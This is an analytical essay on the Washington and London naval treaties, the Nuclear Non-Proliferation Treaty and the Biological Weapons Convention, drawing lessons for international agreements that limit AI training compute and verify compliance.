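The powers tried to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927 and failed. Britain wanted about 70 of them to protect its trade routes, many with six-inch guns, while the Americans wanted fewer, heavier ships. An American admiral threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth". Congress responded to the failure with its largest naval construction bill in a decade.

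The Depression made economy attractive again, and the heads of government took more trouble over the next conference, in London in 1930. The text of the treaty, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 for the United States, Britain and Japan. These three also agreed to remove nine more capital ships from service, which left them with 15, 15 and 9. Their main addition was a set of limits on the total tonnage of smaller warships:

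| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

The table reflects a compromise between an American senator and a Japanese ambassador. Japan got almost exactly 70% of the American tonnage overall, but only 60% in heavy cruisers, which both navies cared about most. To soften this, the United States agreed not to finish the last of its eighteen heavy cruisers until 1938. Only fifteen were expected to be finished by 1935, so Japan would have 72% of the American heavy-cruiser tonnage that year, and its share would then fall.

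The treaty also fixed some earlier oversights by capping most submarines at 2,000 tons and counting carriers of any size toward its limits. France and Italy did not accept the new tonnage limits, so the other three added what became known as an escalator clause. If one of the three felt threatened by an outsider's shipbuilding, it could exceed its limit after explaining why, and the other two could then raise theirs in proportion.

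### Checking compliance without inspectors

Neither treaty provided for inspections. Under the 1922 treaty, each government had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement capital ship or carrier, when it laid the keel and when it finished the ship. It also had to report the ship's displacement and main dimensions. The 1930 treaty required similar reports for most smaller warships.

This worked well for battleships, which were slow to build, hard to hide, and paid for with a great deal of public money. A country that cheated would therefore have been caught before it gained anything.

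A ship's weight was harder to check. The treaties used "standard displacement", which left out fuel. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, explains that American warships needed to carry more fuel because of the distances in the Pacific. If fuel had counted, an American cruiser would have been weaker than an Italian one of the same official tonnage. Leaving out fuel was fair to the Americans, but it meant that a ship's legal weight was never its actual weight at sea.

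An outsider could estimate a ship's displacement from its dimensions:

displacement ≈ length × beam × draught × block coefficient / 35

The dimensions are in feet. Draught is the depth of the hull below the waterline, and the block coefficient is the fraction of a box with the ship's length, width and draught that the hull fills. A ton of seawater takes up 35 cubic feet. A hypothetical cruiser 600 feet long and 60 feet wide, with a block coefficient of 0.55, displaces about 10,200 tons at a draught of 18 feet and about 11,300 tons at 20 feet. An observer on the quay could measure the length and width fairly accurately, but the draught changes whenever the crew loads fuel or stores. A government could therefore hide more than a thousand tons by understating the draught by two feet.

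Several cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. Italy declared its *Zara* class at 10,000 tons, but the ships displaced more than 11,000, and Japan's *Myōkō* class was also roughly 1,000 tons over. Designers sometimes misjudged the weight, but governments that discovered an excess did not announce it. The United States listed its aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons each and left out about 3,000 tons of protection, citing a clause that allowed such additions to existing ships.

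Fanning blames the cheating on a lack of enforcement. The Americans had rejected French proposals for the League of Nations to verify disarmament. By 1933, American and British delegates were suspicious enough of Japan to discuss how to check compliance, but they could not agree on how to punish a violator. Cheating on this scale probably did little harm to the treaties, since an extra thousand tons improved a cruiser but could not change the balance between two fleets.

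### How Japan came to leave

The Japanese navy was divided over the ratio from the start. Katō Tomosaburō thought Japan would be safer under a treaty with a fleet 60% the size of America's than with whatever it could build in an open race. His leading opponent, another admiral named Katō Kanji, declared when Japan accepted the ratio that "war with America starts today!" Katō Tomosaburō became prime minister and built up a group of officers who supported the treaty, but he died in 1923. Katō Kanji organised the opposition and campaigned for 70%.

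The London compromise brought the quarrel into the open. Katō Kanji argued that Japan's honour and safety required a full 70% in heavy cruisers. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, answered that Japan could not win the arms race that would follow a refusal. Members of the Japanese delegation in London had a fistfight over the deal. Emperor Hirohito told Hamaguchi to make every effort to conclude a treaty, and Katō had to give way. Six weeks after Hamaguchi got the treaty ratified, a gunman shot him, and he later died of the wound. Over the next few years, Katō and his allies pushed the treaty's supporters out of the navy's most influential posts.

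The wider political situation also turned against the treaties. Japan invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations. In the 1920s governments had hoped that lower spending would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they found that warship orders created jobs. Japan now demanded a "common upper limit", meaning the same maximum for all three leading navies.

In December 1934 the Japanese government decided to end the Washington treaty. *Washington Treaty* (1934), a report in New Zealand's Waikato Times, describes senior naval officers joyfully sending the news by wireless to their squadrons and bases. The formal notice reached Washington on 29 December. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system and to abolish or drastically limit "aggressive war vessels". Japan had asked the other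 powers to join it in giving notice, but none had agreed.

Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (Hull, 1934) that countries with different defensive needs could be equally secure without equal fleets. This was reasonable, since the United States had two oceans to defend and Britain had a worldwide empire, while Japan could keep its whole fleet in the western Pacific. Equal totals would have made Japan by far the strongest power there. But a Japanese officer could reply that the Americans didn't need to be strong in the western Pacific unless they meant to fight Japan. No ratio could settle the dispute, because the two sides were arguing about who should dominate East Asia.

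The Japanese delegates walked out of the next naval conference, in London, on 15 January 1936. Few people in the United States were alarmed, and the *Los Angeles Times* declared, "So now for a naval race!" The tonnage limits expired at the end of 1936, and Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937.

Britain, the United States and France tried to keep some limits on ship size. Their 1936 treaty (copy held by the National Library of New Zealand) kept the 35,000-ton limit for capital ships and lowered the maximum gun size to 14 inches if the other Washington powers agreed. A list of court exhibits published by Cultural Japan records that Japan rejected the gun limit in March 1937 and refused to reveal its building plans in February 1938. By then it had started building the *Yamato* class, the largest and most heavily armed battleships ever built.

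### What the treaties achieved

The Washington treaty was legally in force for a little over thirteen years, from August 1923 to December 1936. In practice it lasted closer to fifteen, because the powers stopped their battleship programmes when they signed it. According to Dingman, historians now generally agree that the naval treaties reduced defence spending and improved relations while international conditions were favourable. Nobody can say exactly how much the treaties saved, because that depends on how many of the planned ships the three governments would have paid for.

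Many naval officers thought the treaties required too many concessions. In 1922 the American captain Dudley Knox complained in *The Eclipse of American Sea Power* that his country could no longer defend the Philippines. Samuel Eliot Morison, historian of the US Navy in the Second World War, wrote after the war that the treaties had left Guam and the Philippines defenceless and that Americans had died as a result. He thought the navy would have been better prepared if the United States had signed none of them.

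The weakness of this argument is that Congress was unwilling to pay for the navy it was allowed. In the mid-1920s it authorised eight heavy cruisers but funded only two. The 1930 limits were higher than some powers' existing strength, as Eden Camp's *The London Naval Conference* points out, and the United States had to build up to its share. Congress would probably not have paid to fortify Guam either, or to finish the battleships in the 1916 programme. Without a treaty, Japan might well have ended up with more than 60% of American strength.

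The limits may even have helped the Americans prepare. Because they could not count on bases in the western Pacific, their officers worked on carriers and long-range submarines that could operate without them. The Royal Navy, by contrast, was reassured by its remaining lead. Dingman says the treaty reinforced the conservatism of British admirals, who relied too heavily on capital ships and the Singapore base, and that this led to defeat in Southeast Asia in 1942. Japan's admirals became so absorbed in ratios and the great battle that they neglected intelligence and protecting merchant ships from submarines.

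Critics also say the treaties failed to prevent war. *Factors Affecting Arms Control, 1919-39* quotes an analyst who called naval limitation, like Prohibition, a "noble experiment" that failed. Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, describes a more modest aim of leaving each power able to defend itself while making an attack too great a gamble. Japan took that gamble in 1941, five years after the limits had lapsed. Looking back on the defeat, some Japanese historians concluded that the country had prospered under the treaties and might have avoided the war if its politicians had stood up to the admirals.

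The treaties suited Britain and the United States best. Britain kept the largest fleet for some years without outspending a richer rival, and the United States got formal equality without paying for all the ships that would have required. Japan also gained more than its admirals admitted, because the limits held back the United States, which could have built far more ships than Japan could.

### Limiting AI by computing power

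The delegates in 1922 chose to cap tonnage because it was a single number that roughly tracked what people were worried about. A treaty on AI might cap the computing power that developers use to train a model, for much the same reason. The naval treaties suggest that rivals can keep to such a cap for years, especially if a serious violation requires a large, visible site.

The treaties also suggest that developers would quickly improve whatever the cap did not limit. They might look for more efficient training methods, run many smaller models together, or let a finished model use more computing power on each question. They could use chips idled by the cap for this work, just as navies turned battlecruiser hulls into carriers. The cap's drafters would therefore need to monitor how developers used the freed resources and revise the limits more often than the naval powers did. The Washington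 treaty scheduled a conference on technical developments only after eight years.

Many developers would also train models right up to the cap, as navies built cruisers up to 10,000 tons, and a few would go slightly over. Drafters could allow for this by setting the cap well below the level they considered dangerous.

Allocating computing power by country would be riskier. A country with a smaller share would have a lasting grievance, which would grow if it caught up economically or technically. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also places unequal obligations on its members. One alternative is a safety standard that applies equally to every developer. If the parties can agree only on shares, they could set a date for renegotiating them and a rule for adjusting them as circumstances change.

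Each government in an AI agreement would also have to keep its own side committed. Hamaguchi got the London treaty ratified over the objections of the naval staff, but the treaty's opponents stayed in the navy and took control of naval policy within a few years. If the officials and engineers who have to carry out an AI agreement regard it as a defeat, it may not last long after the leaders who signed it leave office.

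## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. It opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. More than 190 countries have joined, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The NPT's terms are more unequal than those of the naval treaties, which allowed Japan three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage and which Japan abandoned within fifteen years. Yet nearly all the members forbidden to acquire nuclear weapons have complied for more than half a century.

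Researchers disagree about how much of that restraint the treaty caused. The treaty is also under unusual strain because of war in Iran and the end of the last limits on American and Russian arsenals.

### The bargain, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* is short, with eleven articles in the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, Russia (which took the Soviet Union's place), Britain, France and China. That date had passed before the treaty opened for signature, so no country could hurry to meet it. India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

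Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to make or accept them.

Article III requires the non-nuclear members to accept safeguards, a system of checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each government tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material and install seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. The five nuclear states don't have to accept safeguards, though they allow some inspections voluntarily. Article III also forbids members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing it, to a non-nuclear country unless safeguards will apply.

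Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to sharing equipment and knowledge. Article V promised cheap nuclear explosions for civil uses such as digging canals, an idea that governments later dropped. Article IV creates a serious weakness, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and the treaty does not forbid such plants. A member can therefore do much of the work towards a weapon legally and under inspection.

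In Article VI, all members promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline and assigns no one to judge whether the five nuclear-weapon states have complied.

Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It has to explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council, but it doesn't need their agreement.

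Changing the treaty is much harder than leaving it, and members have never amended it. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's board. With 191 members, that means at least 96 votes. A majority that meets the same conditions must then ratify the amendment, which binds only the members that have ratified it.

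Several non-nuclear governments were unwilling in 1968 to forgo nuclear weapons forever, so Article X gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. The members extended it indefinitely on 11 May 1995.

The non-nuclear states gave up much of their leverage that day, since they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse. In return they got political promises, including a test-ban treaty by 1996 and progress towards a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it is still not in force because it lacks the required ratifications from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The Middle East zone has not been established.

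### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts nine today: the original four plus China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Dozens of other countries have the money and skill to build a bomb.

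Kennedy was warning the public about a danger, so his numbers are a weak baseline for judging the treaty. Even without it, the number of nuclear-armed states might not have reached 25.

Countries that began work on a bomb and then stopped are more informative. Sweden did weapons research from the 1940s and gave up the option in the 1960s, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty. South Korea began a programme in the early 1970s. The United States pressed it to stop, using the alliance and the finance for South Korea's reactors as leverage. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and soon afterwards cancelled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Taiwan carried on secret work after ratifying the treaty, and the United States made it stop in the 1970s and again in 1988. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them as apartheid was ending, and joined the treaty in 1991.

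Sweden could use the treaty to make its decision not to build nuclear weapons public and binding, and South Africa could use the inspectors to prove that its bombs were gone. Taiwan pursued nuclear weapons despite being a member, and stopped because it depended on American protection.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Their weapons do not violate the treaty, and it gives inspectors no right to search their territory. Better verification cannot close this gap, just as bans in the Holy Roman Empire could not stop ribbon looms in Basel.

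Iraq was a worse embarrassment because it was a member of the treaty and had inspectors in the country. In 1991, after the war over Kuwait, coalition forces found a secret weapons programme. CSIS reports that Iraq had a weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test.

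The inspectors had concentrated on whether Iraq's declarations were correct, with material where Iraq said it was. They had done little to check whether the declarations were complete. Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's board affirmed that the agency had to check both. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. According to CSIS, 133 countries have concluded one.

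In terms of the simple model of defection, the protocol was meant to shorten the detection lag at hidden sites, where it had been longest. But countries can decline to sign it, and the agency still misses things. It largely missed a facility in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

North Korea built a bomb even after it was caught breaking the treaty's rules. It joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium figures were inconsistent. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 but suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested its first bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than ten years' warning, but none found a threat or an offer that would stop a regime already used to isolation.

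### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

CSIS says that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Sceptics reply that most members never wanted nuclear weapons. They think the treaty does more to show which countries do not want the weapons than to restrain those that do, and that it is a "scrap of paper" to a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

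The statistical evidence is divided. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites a survey of 13 quantitative studies. Six found that treaty members were less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. There are few cases, and governments hide their programmes, so changing the start date of one or two programmes can change a study's result.

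A larger difficulty is that countries choose whether to join. Imagine 100 countries, of which 80 have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 would like them. All 80 join the treaty, along with 10 of the 20. Each interested country has a 7% chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, and the treaty makes no difference to that. The annual rates are then

members: (10 × 7%) / 90 ≈ 0.8%, and outsiders: (10 × 7%) / 10 = 7%.

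Members look about nine times less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme, although the treaty has had no effect. A useful study would have to compare the ten members interested in nuclear weapons with the ten interested non-members, which is difficult because countries do not disclose that interest.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). According to CSIS, they used each country's observable characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty. They then paired observations of countries in particular years that looked very similar, except that one country had joined and the other had not. In this matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

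That is a large difference. If those rates stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one attempt would be

1 − (1 − 0.0665)^10 ≈ 50% for a non-member, and 1 − (1 − 0.0114)^10 ≈ 11% for a member.

The rates describe countries like those in the matched sample and shouldn't be applied to others, such as Luxembourg. The method also depends on how well it measures what governments want. If leaders who secretly wanted a bomb tended to stay out of the treaty, and the data didn't capture this, the study would overstate the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested for this and found that such a hidden factor would have to be very large to reverse their result. CSIS considers theirs the most credible estimate so far but thinks the question may have no statistical answer.

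Other scholars give more credit to powerful governments. China's 1964 test surprised both superpowers, and afterwards they worked together on the treaty. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled the treaty as collusion, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each kept their own allies from getting the bomb. Allies with a reliable promise of protection also had less need for one. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that the threat of American sanctions deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting weapons programmes. In his account, sanctions seemed to fail because the countries that went ahead were mostly those with little to lose from them.

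*Durable institution under fire* names wide membership, adaptability, enforcement and fairness as the essential elements of the non-proliferation system, and concludes that two superpowers, and later one, largely sustained them. But collusion between superpowers cannot be the whole explanation, because China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined the treaty in the years after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

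The treaty and pressure from great powers probably made each other more effective. The United States could have pressured Taiwan without a treaty, but a secret programme is easier to condemn when it breaks a signed promise, and easier to find when there are inspectors. CSIS similarly concludes that the treaty has at least made proliferation harder to do and easier to stop. The NPT does not deserve sole credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed states at nine, and there is even less reason to expect the number to stay there if the great powers lost interest in non-proliferation.

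### Iran

Iran has tested the system more severely than any country since North Korea. In 2015 it accepted tight limits on its nuclear work in exchange for sanctions relief, and the IAEA verified its compliance. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) says the withdrawal complicated the dispute over Iran's nuclear activities. Iran later enriched uranium up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons.

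In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same month, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. They attacked Iran again in February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

IAEA inspectors have not returned to Iran's bombed nuclear sites. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026 that estimates Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium at about 441 kilograms. By the agency's standard, that would be enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The agency does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material.

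Inspectors are supposed to check uranium of this kind every month. According to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, by November 2026 they had been unable to track Iran's for about 18 months, and the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material.

The IAEA can report violations but must leave punishment to governments. Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear* (2026) reports that in June the IAEA's board demanded access but did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council. The board reported Iran's non-compliance to the Council in September. The five nuclear-weapon states each have a veto there as permanent members. Two of them, Russia and China, joined Iran in November in declaring that full inspections could resume only after the attacks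 and threats ended. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that no country may suspend its safeguards agreement on its own.

Some Iranian politicians want to leave the treaty. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that members of parliament introduced a withdrawal bill in March. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal. *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, says such calls arose because attacks have destroyed confidence in safeguards. Khatiri's *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) quotes a hardline faction that objects to a system of haves and have-nots and argues that the recent wars prove Iran's need for a deterrent. At least one member of parliament has warned that leaving would look like a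 decision to build a bomb. Iran was still a member in mid-November and officially says it does not want nuclear weapons.

The NPT does not promise that nobody will attack a member's nuclear sites, and Iran had accumulated a large stock of near-weapons-grade uranium. But other governments may notice that Iran, which opened its main plants to inspectors, was bombed, while North Korea, which left the treaty and built weapons, was not. They could conclude that a country should stay far from being able to build a bomb, or that it should build one quickly and in secret. The second conclusion would damage the treaty far more.

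The strikes may have delayed an Iranian bomb, but they also left inspectors unable to monitor the nuclear material. It is hard to judge from outside whether the delay was worth the loss of monitoring.

### New START and the 2026 Review Conference

The five nuclear states have done more about disarmament than their critics sometimes acknowledge. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. Most of the cuts came from American and Russian decisions around the end of the Cold War, some of them set out in treaties.

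The last of those treaties, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It expired in February 2026, and for the first time since 1972 no agreement limits the two largest arsenals. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, but the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* says Trump declined and spoke of a new agreement that would include China. China, whose arsenal is much smaller but growing fast, says it has no interest in such talks.

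NPT members meet every five years or so to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without a final document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to wording about a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied. Conferences had also failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005, but *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that three had never failed in a row before.

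The immediate cause of the 2026 review conference's failure was a dispute over a sentence about Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer included an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its sites. The conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, said he had aimed to make everyone "equally unhappy", but he saw that he had no consensus and never put the draft to the members.

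According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear states disagreed about almost everything else but worked together to remove from the draft specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. Article VI already obliges them to pursue negotiations on disarmament, but the final draft asked only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists other deletions, including criticism of growing arsenals and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Many of the other states thought they had secured that principle in 1995.

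When a review conference ends without an agreed document, members remain bound by the treaty and inspections continue, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out. Elbahtimy finds this reassurance misguided, because a treaty depends on governments continuing to accept it and invest in it. He is probably right over the long run, though the lack of a document is more a symptom of weakening support than a cause of it.

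Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) cites the treaty's 1985 conference as a more hopeful precedent. Nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak, and Israel had bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq. The United States and the Soviet Union could still set aside their disputes and help the members reach agreement because both wanted the treaty to work. The next conference, in 2031, will give some indication of whether the United States, Russia and China still want that.

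### Does it mainly serve the five?

The charge that the treaty serves incumbents is largely true. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it. All five nuclear states are exempt from its main prohibition and its compulsory inspections, and each can veto any amendment. They also face far fewer nuclear-armed rivals than they would without the treaty. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of the five can credibly claim to comply with Article VI.

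The states without nuclear weapons still have a strong reason to stay in the treaty. Suppose a country gains 3 from having a bomb and loses 5 if its neighbour has one. If both build one, each ends up at 3 − 5 = −2. If neither does, each stays at 0. A distant great power's arsenal may also harm them, but it does so whether or not they arm. Each country would like to be the only one with a bomb, but both are better off if neither has one than if both do. A treaty that lets them check on each other can therefore benefit both, even if it unfairly favours the great powers.

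Argentina and Brazil both ran secret nuclear programmes while they were rivals. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and both later joined the NPT. Neither had to build a bomb out of fear that the other was building one. A country has less reason to forgo a bomb if its most feared enemy already has nuclear weapons, whether that enemy is outside the treaty, as Iran's hardliners say of Israel, or inside it.

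Lee and Nacht argue in *Challenges to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that a treaty's effectiveness depends on whether its members think they need it, whether it works as intended, and whether they prefer to keep it. By that standard, resentment of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states matters only if it changes what other members do, and experts disagree about whether it does. Scheinman (2021) writes that supporters of arms control tend to believe that progress on disarmament affects whether other countries seek nuclear weapons or accept tighter rules, while others are less sure.

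So far, the five's failure to disarm has done more to block reforms than to drive members out. A government with no nuclear weapons has little reason to volunteer for more inspections when the five will not even promise to negotiate. Some of the discontent has gone into a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt in 2017 and no nuclear-armed state has joined. *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?* (Pretorius and Sauer, 2022) considers leaving the NPT as a way to force progress on disarmament. This would be risky, because the countries that left would lose their best assurance that their neighbours are not building nuclear weapons, and the five might keep theirs anyway.

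### An NPT or an IAEA for AI

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from this system, usually its inspectorate. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for the most advanced AI. Under their proposal, an international authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers use the results of any project above some threshold of capability or computing power. The IAEA itself has much less power. It counts nuclear material and reports to its board, but it cannot shut down a plant.

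Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) applies the NPT's wider bargain to AI. The United States and its allies would regulate their own most powerful AI, share the benefits with countries that joined, and use their control over advanced chips to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The NPT similarly offers civil nuclear technology to countries that accept safeguards and restricts exports to those that do not. Like the NPT, the plan would be strong mainly because a few governments could enforce it, but those governments would also start out ahead, which is the main source of resentment toward the NPT.

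Mauricio Baker studied the inspections in detail in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concludes that verifying an agreement on AI that relies on thousands of specialised chips need not be harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have managed, provided governments prepare. They would need ways to check how chips have been used without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once there was political will.

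The IAEA's history supports the second recommendation. Governments founded it in 1957, eleven years before the NPT, and it could expand its work in the 1990s because it already had staff, agreements and a reputation. But the expansion took six years and followed a near miss in Iraq, where the IAEA had checked only declared sites. An AI inspectorate that checked only the data centres its members declared would repeat that mistake. Inspectors would also need to look for undeclared data centres, using evidence such as records of chip sales and electricity use.

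The treaty's record suggests that an unequal agreement on AI could last for decades if strong countries enforced it and weaker ones gained something real from it, either access to useful systems or assurance about their rivals. If governments announced that whoever had trained a certain kind of model by next year could keep it, developers would race to qualify, so a cut-off date already past, like the NPT's, would be safer. A country that opened its data centres to inspectors would also want assurance that nobody would use the inspectors' reports to choose targets for attack.

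Kuhn (2022) cautions that researchers know little about what makes arms control institutions resilient, so designers should not rely too heavily on one long-lived treaty. The NPT's broken promises suggest how to improve an agreement in which the leading AI countries ask others to hold back in return for shared benefits or later limits on themselves. The agreement could set a deadline for each promise, appoint an independent body or person to judge whether it had been kept, and require members to renew the agreement about every ten years. Each renewal would carry a greater risk of collapse, but weaker members would keep the leverage that most of the NPT's members gave up in 1995, and stronger members would have a reason to keep their promises before the next vote.

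## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, make or keep germs and toxins as weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, came into force in 1975 and has 189 members. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it applies the same rules to every member, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme while it was a member.

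### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germs in war, but countries could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme when the United States started one during the Second World War.

In 1969 Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, asked for an immediate review of American policy on chemical and biological weapons. According to the document summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Laird wanted officials to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" because it lumped two separate programmes together. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* records that, after the review, the United States kept chemical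 weapons to deter other countries and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Nixon renounced biological weapons unconditionally on 25 November 1969 and limited American biological work to defences such as immunisation.

Nixon said publicly that biological weapons could have massive and uncontrollable consequences. Many military planners also doubted their value, since disease acts slowly, depends on the weather and can spread to the attacker's own side. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter attack, and a cheap means of mass killing would have helped poorer countries more. The United States also faced diplomatic pressure, and its ambassador to the United Nations warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the policy stayed unsettled.

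Nixon was therefore giving up something that his government thought it hardly needed.

### A ban on purposes, without inspectors

Diplomats had discussed chemical and biological weapons together for years when Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in July 1969. The Soviet Union objected that a separate ban might intensify the chemical arms race. According to the negotiating history in the U.S. State Department's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological…*, the United States answered that many countries kept chemical weapons as a deterrent and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. It argued that biological weapons posed "less intractable problems", so a ban on them need not wait for a ban on chemical weapons.

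In March 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons. It and the United States submitted identical drafts that August, and in December the UN General Assembly commended the resulting convention by 110 votes to 0. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls inadequate. China refused to sign and called the convention a "sham". Both joined in 1984.

Article I covers germs and toxins whenever their type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", as well as equipment designed to deliver them. The convention has no list of forbidden organisms, because a vaccine factory may need to grow the same ones as a weapons plant. Article I applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so a virus designed with AI falls under it without any amendment.

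The drawback is that an inspector would have to judge what the work was for. Negotiators doubted that anyone could do this reliably, and the Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors. Governments that saw little military value in biological weapons had little reason to delay the treaty over verification.

Members had nine months to destroy their stocks, and nobody checked that they did. The heads of American federal departments certified to the president that their departments were in full compliance as of 26 December 1975. The Soviet government told the other members that it had no biological weapons.

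A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Soviet Union had a veto there and could have blocked any investigation of itself. Russia made the only formal complaint so far in 2022, when it accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Independent experts had already debunked the claim, and the Council declined to investigate.

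### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

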